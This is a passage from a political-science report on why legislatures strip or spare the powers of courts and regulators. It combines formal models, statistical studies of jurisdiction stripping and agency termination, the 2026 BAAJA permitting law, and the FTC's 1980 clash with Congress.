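*g* + (*d*/(1 − *d*)) × [(1 − *q*)*g* − *qc*] ≤ 0

Suppose *d* = 0.9, *g* = 1 and *c* = 3, so later periods have a total weight of 9. If the party expects to be in opposition half the time, each later period is worth −1 on average. Stripping is then worth 1 − 9 = −8, so the party leaves the powers alone. If it expects to be in opposition only a fifth of the time, each later period is worth 0.2 on average. Stripping is then worth 1 + (9 × 0.2) = 2.8, so the party strips the powers.

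Rearranging the formula shows that restraint is worthwhile when *q* is at least *g*/(*d*(*g* + *c*)), which is about 0.28 here. Because this must hold for both parties, and one is in office whenever the other is in opposition, the theory requires elections competitive enough that each party expects to spend between about 28% and 72% of future periods in opposition.

Restraint also depends on *d* and *g*. If *d* falls to 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.5, and even two evenly matched parties are only just willing to hold back. If *d* stays at 0.9 but *g* rises to 3, the threshold is about 0.56, which the two parties cannot both meet. Moderate rulings help sustain restraint because they leave the governing party less to gain by attacking the court.

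Huq (2021), in *Why Judicial Independence Fails*, gives two reasons to think the gain from controlling American courts is larger than the Constitution's framers expected. They did not foresee that party loyalty would drive national politics, or how often Congress would pass vague statutes, which leave judges room to follow their own policy preferences. The framers also relied more on checks that operate after political interference than on checks that prevent it. Huq's point about vague statutes probably applies even more strongly to regulators, since Congress often asks them to fill in the details of a law by writing rules.

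The example treats *q* as fixed, but a party may attack an institution to stay in office. Suppose weakening a court that hears election disputes would cut a party's chance of being in opposition from 0.5 to 0.2. Stripping would then be worth 2.8 even to a party that would otherwise have had even odds. *Judges and Politicians*, a chapter on the origins of judicial independence, similarly argues that competition reduces judicial independence in regimes that are neither secure democracies nor secure autocracies, because weak incumbents need obedient courts more than strong ones do.

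Davis, in *The "Case" for Independent Courts*, argues instead that autocrats who fear losing office become more willing to tolerate independent courts, which might protect them from reprisals. The disagreement may depend on whether a leader who loses office can expect the court to survive. Few regulators have much influence over who wins elections, though an electoral commission might.

### A regulator that only one side wants

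By contrast, a party that values no power its rival would strip always gains more by stripping powers than by restraint, no matter how patient it is or how close the elections are. Its *c* is zero, so stripping is worth *g* now plus *g* in every later period in office, and that total is positive at any value of *q*.

Versteeg (2026) explains in *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing* that competing factions value independent courts partly because they expect to lose some elections and want their basic rights protected when they do. A party can want that protection even if it dislikes most of a court's judgments.

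A regulator usually has a narrow purpose, and one party may reject that purpose. Suppose one party opposes limits on industrial emissions and the other supports them. If the first party strips the environmental regulator of its powers, its rival cannot retaliate by weakening the same regulator further. When the rival returns to office, it can only restore the powers, which leaves the first party no worse off than if it had never removed them.

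The rival could retaliate against a different regulator. For example, the first party might value the immigration enforcement agency, which its rival would like to weaken. If the parties treat the two agencies as parts of one bargain, each has something to lose, so *c* is positive for both. With *d* = 0.9 and evenly matched parties, restraint is the better choice if the loss is at least 1.2 times the gain.

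This bargain is hard to sustain. The rival must be willing to spare the immigration agency in return, because a party that expects an attack anyway gains nothing by holding back. Each party must also see an attack on one agency as a breach of the whole bargain, and the attacker can always claim that this agency was a special case. A party that wants less regulation of every kind may not value any regulator enough for the threat of retaliation to deter it, although the bargain could include something else it cares about, such as the courts or the police.

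Sometimes a government leaves an institution's powers alone without any bargain, because the institution is useful to it now. Whittington (2005), in *Interpose Your Friendly Hand*, argues that elected officials may support an active court if it is sympathetic and can remove obstacles to their agenda. A regulator can be useful in the same way if it issues rules that a divided legislature would not pass. This protection is likely to end when the regulator starts to obstruct the government.

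### Promises to lenders and investors

A legislature may also leave an institution alone because people will lend or invest only if they trust the institution to survive. North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) starts with a king who borrows money and may repay it only because he wants to borrow again. He loses that reason if he finds another lender. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale.

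Reputation can also fail to bind a king in a major war, when he might lose his throne and so cares little about future loans. In the repeated game, *d* would fall. Lenders therefore want institutions that hold the ruler to his promises when his reputation no longer does. North and Weingast call such an arrangement self-enforcing if the main parties still have an incentive to keep the bargain after making it.

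Before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, England's Stuart kings often forced their subjects to lend. The Crown borrowed £111,891 in 1604–05, supposedly for one year, and still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609. After the revolution, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change its agreements, and Parliament represented people with wealth. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold by 1697. North and Weingast take this as evidence that lenders now believed the government's promises.

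Historians have challenged this account. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) reports their argument that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688, and that neither interest rates nor the enforcement of property rights improved sharply afterwards. England was also fighting an expensive war with France, so part of the rise in borrowing reflects the government's need for money. Lenders still had to be willing to lend, but the rise alone can't show how much of their confidence came from the new institutions.

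Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, finds the account incomplete for a different reason. He argues that, in a society divided between owners of land and owners of capital, the effect of extra veto points depends on how partisan interests line up. More veto points should make promises more credible on average, but he considers them neither necessary nor sufficient for credibility. Lenders who are too few to control a veto point may still be safe if allies who need their support on other issues control one. A regulator's supporters could gain protection in the same way.

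Governments use independent regulators to make promises that a later majority may want to break, such as low inflation or a fair return for investors in a new power station. Majone (1996), in *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility*, argues that this is why democracies need "non-majoritarian institutions", public bodies outside the direct control of voters and their representatives. Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, calls this the credibility hypothesis and examines whether it can explain why western European governments gave away so many regulatory powers.

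The hypothesis explains why a government would create an independent regulator better than why a later one would keep it. A majority that wants to break the promise also has a reason to remove the regulator that enforces it. Levinson and Sachs point out that delegating a decision protects a policy only if the delegation is hard to reverse, a condition they consider crucial but often overlooked. Delegation may still help if attacking the regulator would alarm investors more than changing the policy directly.

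Investors want some regulators to survive but not others. Buyers of government bonds have reason to defend a central bank that controls inflation, and a power company's investors may defend a regulator that guarantees fair prices. The same investors may welcome the repeal of costly safety rules. A frontier-AI regulator would gain this kind of protection if insurers or business customers relied on its approval of models, but investors in the developers might want it abolished.

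### Laws that create their own defenders

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics." He was generalising from tariffs, which help some industries grow and give those industries a reason to fight to keep them. Political scientists call this effect policy feedback.

Social Security, the American public pension programme, is the standard example. Before it existed, older Americans were neither politically active nor especially powerful. The programme gave them benefits to defend and the resources to organise, and they became a formidable interest group. Franklin Roosevelt meant it to be hard to repeal, and boasted that "no damn politician" could scrap it.

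Levinson and Sachs summarise the political scientist Paul Pierson's explanation of why such arrangements become harder to change over time. Starting a new institution is expensive, and once it exists, people make investments that are useful only while it lasts. They learn to work with it and expect others to do the same, so any one group would be worse off leaving it. Those who have invested also gain more power to block change. A firm that has trained its staff and designed its products around one set of rules may therefore oppose replacing them, even if it opposed them at first.

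Policy feedback can also weaken a law's opponents. Eric Patashnik, another political scientist they cite, found that airline deregulation made the industry less cohesive. Because airlines now had to compete with each other, they could no longer press as effectively for the old restrictions on competition.

Levinson and Sachs call these political barriers "functional" entrenchment, as opposed to "formal" entrenchment through legal rules about elections, legislation or constitutional amendment. They illustrate the difference with Posner and Vermeule's example of a ban on bicycles in a park. If a legislature cannot make the ban unrepealable, it could replace the park's concrete paths with gravel, which would make it expensive to bring cyclists back.

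Levinson and Sachs describe similar choices for a coalition that wants to protect a climate law. It could seek a constitutional amendment, pass a statute that claims to be unrepealable, or issue tradable emission permits so that the companies holding them would lose money if the law were repealed. Courts rarely object to the permit approach, though Levinson and Sachs doubt that it is easier to justify democratically than legal entrenchment.

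Political entrenchment can overcome an expiry date. Congress wrote the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 to lapse at the end of 2010, but their design created a constituency for extending them. Congress extended them, then made most of them permanent in January 2013. A sunset clause is therefore less dangerous to a regulator if the people who benefit from its powers have time to organise before they expire.

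Levinson and Sachs count a policy as entrenched only if it survives even though a current majority would prefer to change it. Laws against murder are not entrenched in this sense, because nearly everyone still wants them, and Social Security may not be either.

Regulators attract defenders less easily than pension programmes do, because retired people see their monthly payments, while someone who avoids an accident because of an inspection may never know it. A regulator's strongest defenders may be businesses that sell inspections or audits, or regulated firms that have already paid to comply. A regulator that depends on the firms it oversees for political support may become reluctant to act against them. Levinson and Sachs cite the legal scholar Jonathan Macey, who argued that an agency that regulates a single industry is especially likely to strengthen that industry's lobby.

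A hostile majority can also weaken a regulator's defenders before trying to cut its powers. In 2011, Wisconsin's Republican legislature sharply restricted public-sector unions, which generally supported Democrats, but exempted all the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. Opponents of a regulator could similarly defund the groups that bring complaints to it, and then face less resistance.

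### A line that everyone can see

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats restraining officials as a coordination problem among citizens. In his model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups. If he abuses one group, the two can remove him together, but a group that resists alone will fail and be worse off for trying. Each group therefore resists only if it expects the other to join in. The ruler can make joint resistance less likely by sharing what he takes from one group with the other.

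A clear limit on the ruler's conduct helps the two groups act together. Both can see when he crosses it, and each can expect the other to react. If he expects them to react, he has a selfish reason to stay within the limit, and no court has to enforce it.

Dragu and Polborn (2013) apply similar reasoning to officials who are ordered to violate human rights. An official can more easily refuse if others are likely to refuse too. Laws can help officials predict each other's behaviour, but only if everyone knows roughly what the laws require and knows that everyone else does. Dragu and Polborn conclude that publicising human rights law can itself improve compliance.

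Some attacks on an institution are obvious. Opponents of Roosevelt's 1937 plan to add Supreme Court justices may have found it easier to recognise as a threat because justices are easy to count. *The Origins (and Fragility) of Judicial Independence* (Grove, 2018) describes how politicians came to treat several measures against the federal courts as "out of bounds". Abolishing a regulator is similarly obvious, but a legislature can weaken one less visibly. If legislators cut a regulator's budget by 5% a year, they will halve it in about 14 years, and its supporters may never agree on which cut to resist.

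Congress can use an ordinary statute to make a later change of course more visible. The Gramm–Rudman Act of 1985 set targets for reducing the federal deficit. A later majority could legally abandon them, but the Act's designers hoped that doing so openly would be politically risky. Visibility did not stop Congress from loosening the targets in 1987 and replacing them in 1990.

A visible breach may also fail to unite the two sides against it. When a governing party strips powers from a regulator its supporters dislike, those supporters share the gain, like Weingast's favoured group. They will object only if they value the rule against stripping powers more than this victory. They might do so because they fear that the other party will later strip powers from a regulator they need, but then coordination again depends on both sides having something to lose.

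### What would count against each theory

The theories overlap, so a regulator's survival may fit several of them. For example, independent courts in closely divided democracies fit Stephenson's theory but do not prove that the parties are restraining themselves. Boston, Carlson and colleagues argue in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence* that competition within a legislature can increase the independence courts have in practice, and that courts step in when legislatures are ineffective. A party in such a legislature might want to attack the courts but be unable to.

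| Theory | What it predicts | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual restraint (Stephenson) | Closely matched parties spare powers that both value; a party that expects to stay in office is less restrained | Closely matched parties often strip such powers, or secure majorities spare powers they dislike just as often |
| Credible commitment (North and Weingast; Majone) | Regulators that investors rely on last longer, and attacks on them raise the cost of borrowing or investment | Investors ignore such attacks, or regulators without investors behind them last just as long |
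| Policy feedback (Pierson and Patashnik, as Levinson and Sachs describe them) | A power becomes safer as people organise around it | Legislatures strip old powers as readily as new ones, or strip them despite well-organised defenders |
| Coordination (Weingast) | Open attacks provoke a wider backlash than gradual cuts of similar effect, including among the governing party's supporters | Voters react the same way to both, or object only when the other party is responsible |

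Older regulators can look safer than new ones even if no regulator becomes safer with age. Suppose that half of all new regulators have powerful enemies and lose their powers within ten years, while the other half have none and keep theirs indefinitely. The regulators that still have their powers after ten years will all be ones that never had powerful enemies. To support the policy feedback theory, researchers would need to show that a regulator's defenders grew stronger over time and that their resistance changed what the legislature did.

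## Statistical evidence: how often courts and agencies lose powers

Congress quite often limits what courts may review, but it rarely takes a whole subject away from them. Governments close agencies more often than scholars once believed. Researchers know much less about how often surviving regulators lose individual powers, although that rate would be the best measure of how secure those powers are.

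### How often Congress limits review of agencies

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets people challenge most decisions of federal agencies in court, but Congress can write a different rule into any later law. Selin and Clouser McCann (2026), in *The First Branch*, measured how often it has done so, using a dataset of 420 significant laws enacted between 1947 and 2016. A law counted as significant if journalists at the time or historians afterwards thought it important. The dataset's compilers searched the full text of these laws for words such as "court", "appeal" and "review", and classified the provisions they found.

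Of the 420 laws, 152 changed the default rules on court review. Selin and Clouser McCann count 92 of these, about 22% of the total, as jurisdiction stripping. But only 33 of those 92, just under 8% of all the laws, barred every court from reviewing some agency decision. The other 59 specified which court would hear challenges. For instance, a 1968 law sent disputes over misleading poultry labels straight to the federal courts of appeals. Trial judges could no longer hear these cases, but the courts as a whole kept their power to review them.

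Even an outright bar on court review can be very narrow. In 2012 Congress listed the factors that the Department of Transportation must consider when it works with states on transport in metropolitan areas, and barred courts from hearing claims that the department had ignored them. The bar was part of a compromise to win votes for a broader transport law, and legislators complained at the time that environmental groups kept using lawsuits to delay projects.

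Congress may also put the limit on the courts in the same law that gives an agency its authority, as it did in parts of the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which overhauled financial regulation. Such a limit keeps new cases out of the courts without removing any they were already hearing, and it makes the agency's new power harder to challenge. Many of the laws in this count therefore show Congress strengthening regulators.

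The timing of the outright bars supports the same conclusion, since they were most common when William Rehnquist and John Roberts led the Supreme Court and the justices seemed increasingly sceptical of agencies. Limits on courts appeared most often in laws on the economy and transport, followed by defence and health. Laws on science, space and technology contained only one, in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. It sent constitutional challenges to the Act's rules on indecent online material to a three-judge panel, with a direct appeal to the Supreme Court.

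To explain when Congress limits courts, Selin and Clouser McCann built a model in which legislators and the president write a law before they know how an agency will use it, choosing how far to shield the agency from politicians and how far to expose it to lawsuits. The agency then learns how the law works in practice, which the legislators and the president cannot see, and decides what to do. Lawsuits help Congress learn about decisions it would dislike, but they also slow the agency down and put technical questions before judges who may know less than the agency.

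The model predicts that Congress will limit courts less often when party strength is changing quickly, because legislators are then less sure how an agency will use its authority. The prediction also depends on how the agency is protected from politicians. If the president cannot freely appoint and dismiss the agency's leaders, Congress should want judges to oversee it. If politicians cannot easily review the agency's decisions, perhaps because it runs its own lawsuits or does not depend on annual budgets, Congress has chosen to trust its expertise and should want to keep judges from reviewing those decisions too.

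The estimates match these predictions. The probability that a law limits the courts falls by 8.1 percentage points with one extra unit on an index of protection from appointment and dismissal, and rises by 7.7 points with one extra unit on an index of freedom from political review. Limits are also less common when the number of Republicans in Congress swings more widely. Each result is statistically significant.

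These effects are large compared with the average of 22%, but the models account for only 2% to 4% of the variation between laws, so they are of little use for predicting what Congress will do in any particular case. The outcome also combines the 33 outright bars with the 59 laws that only name a court. Congress may have quite different reasons for the two, and the estimates cannot show which of them accounts for the result.

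The finding about swings in party strength loosely fits Stephenson's theory of mutual restraint. A party that may soon be in opposition has a reason to let judges check agencies its rivals will run. But the default rules could equally have stayed in place because an unstable coalition found it hard to agree on anything else.

A study of significant laws misses any limits in minor ones. Dolbow (2024), in *Barring Judicial Review*, searched the United States Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, and found at least 190 provisions that expressly bar courts from reviewing agency action. That is the total at one date, not the number Congress adds or repeals each year. Some of the recent disputes over these bars arose in Medicare, immigration and patent law. The reach of a bar can be unclear. Dolbow notes in *Judicial Review Bars in the Patent System, Medicare, and Beyond* that litigants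 commonly argue over whether a bar covers only an agency's decisions in individual cases or also its general policies.

### Broad attacks on the courts

Members of Congress have often proposed much broader limits. For *The Limits of Judicial Independence* (2011), the political scientist Tom Clark collected several hundred bills to curb the federal courts, going back to 1877. Hardly any became law. Some would have removed jurisdiction, while others would have changed the number of justices or made it harder for them to strike down laws. The bills came in bursts, including one in the 1930s and another after the Supreme Court's rulings on segregation and criminal procedure in the 1950s and 1960s.

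Clark argues that sponsors often introduce these bills to please voters, without expecting them to pass. The bills may still affect the courts. He found that the Supreme Court struck down fewer federal laws after members of Congress had introduced more of these bills, and he suggests that the justices read them as a sign of falling public support for the Court. If he is right, an institution can use its legal powers less without losing any of them, and a count of enacted laws would miss this change.

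Grove, who finds no convention against stripping courts of jurisdiction, argued in 2011 that broad bills to do so fail because of veto points, the stages at which a bill can be blocked. Getting a bill past all of them usually takes more than a bare majority, so a minority party that likes what the courts are doing can usually block it.

The Pledge Protection Act of 2004 is one of her examples. American schoolchildren recite a Pledge of Allegiance that describes the country as "under God", and a federal appeals court had ruled in 2002 that public schools could not lead pupils in those words. The bill would have stopped every federal court, including the Supreme Court, from hearing challenges to the phrase. The House passed it by 247 votes to 173, with Republicans voting 210 to 7 in favour and Democrats 165 to 35 against. Democrats then blocked it in the Senate.

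The parties had taken opposite sides in the late nineteenth century, when Democrats thought federal judges favoured big business. In March 1880 the House voted 162 to 74 for the Culberson bill, which would have removed federal jurisdiction over many lawsuits involving corporations. Only one Democrat opposed it. Senate Republicans blocked such proposals.

These votes are fairly strong evidence that no widely accepted norm held House members back, since large majorities voted openly to take cases from the courts. They are weaker evidence of how members would have voted if their votes had been decisive. A Republican with doubts about the Pledge bill could support it in 2004 to please voters at home and rely on the Senate to stop it.

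Party interest does not explain the whole record either. The Reagan administration opposed bills to remove cases on school prayer and abortion from the courts, although it disliked many of the courts' rulings on both subjects. Grove suggests that the executive branch may have its own reasons to protect the courts. It may, for example, need federal law to mean the same thing in every state.

Veto points also help explain why narrow limits pass much more easily. Few people will fight over who may review a transport planning decision, and sponsors can trade the provision for votes on something else. A bill about the Pledge or abortion immediately attracts organised opponents, and its sponsors may have nothing to offer them in exchange.

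### The permitting law of 2026

In late 2026 Congress placed unusually wide limits on the courts, with votes from both parties. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) aims to speed up approval of projects such as power lines, pipelines and data centres. Much of it rewrites the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a 1970 law that requires federal agencies to study and disclose the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Opponents of a project often sue, arguing that the study was inadequate.

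BAAJA makes such lawsuits harder to bring and less useful to win. Challengers to most NEPA documents now have 150 days to sue instead of six years, according to Cox, Castle & Nicholson's *Federal Reform Bill Promises Faster Permitting For Renewable Energy Projects* (2026). They must show direct harm, have raised their objections in detailed comments beforehand, and go straight to a court of appeals. If they win, judges can only send the approval back to the agency, not cancel it or permanently halt the project because of a NEPA violation. The agency has 180 days to correct the approval, and the project may continue in the meantime. Courts can no longer review some steps in the environmental study at all, according to Foley & Lardner's *Congress Passes BAAJA* (2026).

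The effect may be smaller than this list suggests. Cox, Castle & Nicholson, a law firm, points out that courts already rarely halted projects on NEPA grounds alone, so the loss of the power to cancel approvals matters more. It expects challengers to rely on other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act, under which judges keep their usual remedies. Sambhav Sankar of the environmental law group Earthjustice is more pessimistic, arguing in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* (2026) that NEPA will be almost impossible to enforce without meaningful remedies, especially against officials who act in bad faith.

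Courts can also lose a good deal of practical power in ways that the figure of 92 laws does not capture, as BAAJA shows. Selin and Clouser McCann would count it as jurisdiction stripping because it names a court and puts some questions beyond review. Their measure would miss its ban on cancelling approvals, because the measure covers which courts can hear a case but not what those courts can order.

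The legal scholar Vladeck (2026), in *263. Congress Should Press Pause on BAAJA*, accepted that environmental reviews had taken far too long and praised the bill's plans for new power lines. But he objected to its sharp limits on courts, which he thought would give the executive branch too much authority that nobody could effectively review. He also objected that the bill would make the Trump administration's permits very hard for later administrations to undo, and that it had reached the Senate floor without a hearing or committee report. He wanted the next Congress to decide. Vladeck disclosed that he sits on the board of Earthjustice, which has an interest in the outcome, though his complaint about procedure does not depend on views about environmental policy.

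Supporters rejected that complaint. Xan Fishman of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, replied in Texas Public Radio's *Unpacking BAAJA, the permitting reform bill* (2026) that Congress had debated the subject for over a decade and that senators had spent more than a year negotiating this bill. Critics answered that those negotiations took place in private. Four senators, two from each party, had published the bill's text on 30 September, shortly before the midterm elections.

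The Senate first voted 73 to 25 to advance the bill on 9 November, according to Legal 500's *Senate Advances Bipartisan Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026). It later voted 70 to 27 to end debate, which required 60 votes, according to Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026). Support had fallen by the final vote on 19 November, when the bill passed 62 to 33. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) lists 47 Republicans, 14 Democrats and one independent in favour. The House approved the bill 249 to 176 on 1 December, and President Trump signed it two days later, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026).

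Grove's account is compatible with this result. Veto points protect courts only if a large enough group is willing to use them. Democrats might have formed that group, but BAAJA divided them. Those who wanted more renewable energy stood to gain from its provisions on power lines, and Sheldon Whitehouse, one of its Democratic sponsors, called it potentially the biggest climate bill ever actually implemented. The Pledge bill had offered its opponents no comparable benefit.

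Like the courts, federal agencies and states lost powers. Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill* explains that BAAJA generally prevents federal agencies from revoking, suspending or materially changing a permit once it is in effect, with exceptions for cases such as fraud and immediate threats to health or safety. Critics call the results "forever permits". BAAJA also narrows states' authority under the Clean Water Act to certify projects affecting their waters. A count of agency closures would miss these changes because all the agencies concerned still exist.

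### How long agencies last

Most statistical work on agencies counts closures. Herbert Kaufman began it with *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which found that 148 of 175 organisations that existed inside American executive departments in 1923, or 85%, still existed in 1973. Kaufman counted an organisation as alive if it had kept a distinct identity, even under a new name or in another department.

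Later researchers have mostly used hazard rates. An agency's hazard rate is the probability that it will close in a given year if it is still open when the year begins. Suppose a government starts with 200 agencies and closes 10 in the first year, which is a hazard rate of 5%. If it closes 19 of the remaining 190 in the second year, the hazard rate has doubled to 10%.

Small annual risks add up. If agencies had a constant 2% chance of closing each year, about 55% would still be open after 30 years. At 4%, about 29% would be. Kaufman's figures correspond to a risk of roughly a third of 1% a year if the risk was constant, which would make federal organisations very durable.

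David Lewis reached a different conclusion in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002). He used the federal government's official manual to track agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 62% of them had ended by 1997.

Much of the gap comes from method. Kaufman compared two dates, so an agency that opened in 1933 and closed in 1943 appears on neither of his lists. The organisations on his 1923 list had also survived their early years. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, including those outside the main departments, so his data included the ones that closed early. Hazard rates also let him treat recent agencies fairly, because an agency that opened in 1995 counts only for the two years or so before his data ended.

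Lewis's 62% nevertheless overstates the danger from legislatures. William Howell and Lewis found in *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002) that presidents and their officials had created more than half of the agencies that began in this period without a specific law. The executive can often close such an agency without one too. The 62% also includes some agencies that a reorganisation had replaced, and their work may have continued under a successor. The share of regulators that Congress set up by statute and then abolished outright must be lower, though Lewis's figure does not show by how much.

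### Which agencies are most at risk

A change in who governs is the most common explanation for a higher hazard. Lewis found that American agencies were more likely to close once politicians from the party opposed to their creators took control. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found in *After Enactment* (2010) that a federal domestic program became more likely to lose its funding as the party make-up of Congress moved away from that of the Congress that created it.

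The British evidence on changes of government is mixed. *The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2016) studied executive agencies, which carry out work such as issuing driving licences on behalf of ministers. It found that agencies were more likely to be abolished after a change of governing party, prime minister or departmental minister. Ministers seemed keen to make their mark by ending agencies a predecessor had set up, particularly those getting a lot of media attention. An agency's record of meeting its targets made no clear difference.

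Stephen Greasley and Chris Hanretty, in *Credibility and Agency Termination under Parliamentarism* (2016), studied a broader group of British public bodies that work at arm's length from ministers and found no effect from political turnover. The conflict with James and colleagues' findings is less serious than it seems, because Greasley and Hanretty's data run from 1985 to 2008, when Britain changed its governing party only once, in 1997. James and colleagues covered 1989 to 2012, which includes the 2010 election, and also counted changes of minister, which are far more frequent. Neither study has enough changes of governing party to settle the question.

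James and colleagues' results may apply to few regulators. British executive agencies are generally parts of a government department, and ministers can usually close one without an Act of Parliament. An independent regulator with its own statute has more protection.

An agency's purpose also seems to affect its chances of survival. Greasley and Hanretty found that bodies meant to make a government's promises more credible were less likely to close than others. This supports the prediction, from Majone and from North and Weingast, that regulators with investors' support last longer. It does not show that this support was the reason, since governments might also value these bodies for their expertise or find them harder to replace.

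In separate work from 2004, Lewis found that American agencies with more insulation from the president lasted longer. But Congress may insulate the agencies it most wants to keep, in which case insulation would explain less of their longevity. The Supreme Court has since removed much of that insulation in *Trump v. Slaughter*, so the older figures may be a poor guide to how long agencies will last in future.

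Daniel Carpenter and Lewis found in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) that an American agency's risk of termination rises at first and then falls as it ages. They argued that this happens because politicians judge an agency mainly by its failures, which are rare. In their account, politicians know little about a new agency and tend to wait. Over the next few years some agencies make a serious mistake and lose support, while the others build up a reassuring record.

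The later fall in the hazard fits policy feedback theory, though it could also appear if the weakest agencies closed first. Early closures cannot explain the initial rise, because they would lower the average hazard from the start. At least some agencies must therefore become more vulnerable in their first years, so a quiet first year or two is not a sign that a new regulator is safe.

| Study | What it followed | What counted as an ending |
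|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 organisations in US executive departments, 1923 and 1973 | Loss of a distinct identity, whatever the name |
| Lewis; Carpenter and Lewis | US agencies that began between 1946 and 1997 | Abolition, or replacement in a reorganisation |
| Berry, Burden and Howell | US domestic programs that began between 1971 and 2003 | Loss of funding |
| James and colleagues | UK executive agencies, 1989–2012 | End of the agency as a separate organisation |
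| Greasley and Hanretty | UK public bodies at arm's length from ministers, 1985–2008 | End of the body as a separate organisation |

### Powers lost by agencies that survive

All these studies count how often organisations or programs end, which is a poor measure of how often powers are lost. When Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, most of the office's powers passed to other bank regulators. The federal firearms bureau still exists, but for decades a rider has stopped it from using one of its powers.

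Studies of agency survival could miss large losses of power. If a legislature removed one power a year from each of ten regulators that started with twenty powers each, it would have taken half of the 200 powers after ten years. All ten regulators would still exist, so a study of agency survival would report a hazard of zero.

No dataset appears to record each power a regulator has held and when it gained and lost that power. Some researchers have counted particular ways of removing powers. Jason MacDonald's *Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions* (2010) found that Congress used riders more when it disagreed with the executive branch about policy. In *Congress in Reverse* (2020), Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead tracked the repeal of major federal laws since the 1870s, but many of those laws gave no regulator any powers.

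A full dataset would be difficult to build. One statute can grant dozens of powers, and researchers would have to decide whether a reworded clause had narrowed any of them. A rider may last one year or be renewed in every budget for thirty years. Researchers would also need to know which powers a regulator was using, since repealing an obsolete power takes very little away from the regulator.

Regulators probably lose individual powers more often than they close, because legislators can narrow a single power in a spending bill or, as with BAAJA, in a package of several hundred pages.

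## Case histories: regulators whose powers legislatures cut or tried to cut

No dataset records each power that regulators gain and lose, so the best evidence on how they lose them comes from individual cases. This section covers six well-known attempts since 1980 to cut a regulator's powers, five American and one British. For each, it describes which power the legislature targeted, what instrument it used, who objected, and whether the power survived or was restored. It also matters whether the objectors were defending the regulator's policies or a norm against taking its powers away.

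### The Federal Trade Commission, 1980

The FTC can forbid "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In 1978, after petitions from three advocacy groups, it proposed using this power to restrict television advertising to children. According to *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* (Beales 2004), the plan would have banned all advertising to audiences with many children under about eight, and advertising of the sugary foods worst for teeth to audiences with many children aged eight to eleven. Companies advertising other sugary foods to the older group would also have had to pay for health messages.

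Michael Pertschuk, the FTC's chairman, expected the plan to be fairly safe politically. In a lecture three years later, he admitted he had assumed that few legislators would side with "junk food" advertisers against children (Pertschuk, 1981, *Stoning the National Nanny*). But the *Washington Post*, which usually supported the agency, ridiculed the proposal as the work of a "great national nanny". Opponents could then present the FTC, rather than the advertisers, as the threat to parents' authority. The industries concerned reportedly raised $16 million to fight the plan.

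Other industries joined in, including funeral directors, who faced a rule requiring them to list their prices, and life insurers, whose policies the FTC had been studying. By Pertschuk's account, for almost every major FTC proceeding that had upset an industry, at least one committee or chamber voted at some point to stop it. They could do so easily because Congress had to renew the FTC's authorisation, the law that permits its funding, every three years, and the agency's opponents could attach limits to the renewal bill. Riegel (1981), in *The FTC in the 1980's*, called the renewal requirement the agency's "Achilles' heel".

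The FTC's defenders appealed to the principle that Congress should not interfere in pending cases and rulemakings. Michael Sohn, the agency's general counsel, said this was their strongest argument. It spared them from defending each proposal on its merits, and it suited White House staff who disliked the advertising plan. They chose it partly for convenience, but it seems to have had some effect. Pertschuk recalls that even James Broyhill, a conservative Republican negotiating the final bill, grew uneasy when the press questioned whether Congress should meddle in pending cases.

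The FTC's defenders also made it politically riskier to restrict the agency. Nearly a hundred newspapers ran editorials, most of them aimed at Congress, and the television programme *60 Minutes* showed senators championing one industry after another. Older people wrote to their representatives about funeral prices. President Jimmy Carter, who was fighting for his party's nomination, promised to veto any bill that would "cripple" the agency. On 24 April 1980 he told the negotiators from both chambers which provisions he would not accept, and the senators among them gave way. A week later the FTC's funding lapsed and it briefly shut down, which Beales calls almost unprecedented for a single agency in a dispute over policy.

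The resulting law, the *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980*, took away less than either chamber had wanted. It barred the FTC from issuing a rule on children's advertising on the ground that it was unfair, in the pending proceeding or any "substantially similar" one. The FTC could still act against deception. For three years it could not spend money to start any new rule that treated advertising as unfair, and Congress later added a fourth year, according to a note in the U.S. Code. It could study the insurance business only at the request of a congressional committee. The two chambers, acting together, could also veto its future rules without the president. They used this veto once, against a rule on used cars in 1982, before the courts found it unconstitutional.

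Carter signed the Act because he thought the FTC's existence was at stake. In his *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 2313* (Carter, 1980), he objected that the original bills would have ended specific proceedings, and warned that justice would suffer if powerful interests could turn to politics "as an alternative to the legal process". He was objecting to the act of removing the FTC's powers as well as to its effect on consumers, but on a narrow ground, borrowed from the idea that legislators should not decide court cases. Carter also called the two-chamber veto over future rules "unwise and unconstitutional" and hoped a court would test it. But he welcomed other limits on FTC rulemaking, such as a duty to find the least burdensome way of achieving its goals.

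Congress also had no tradition of leaving the FTC alone. MacLeod, Brunins and Kertesz, in *Three Rules and a Constitution*, call the advertising ban "a rare rebuke for a regulatory agency", but they also describe an earlier one. In 1964 the FTC ordered cigarette companies to warn smokers that cigarettes could kill them. The next year Congress replaced the order with a milder warning on packets and barred the FTC from requiring any other.

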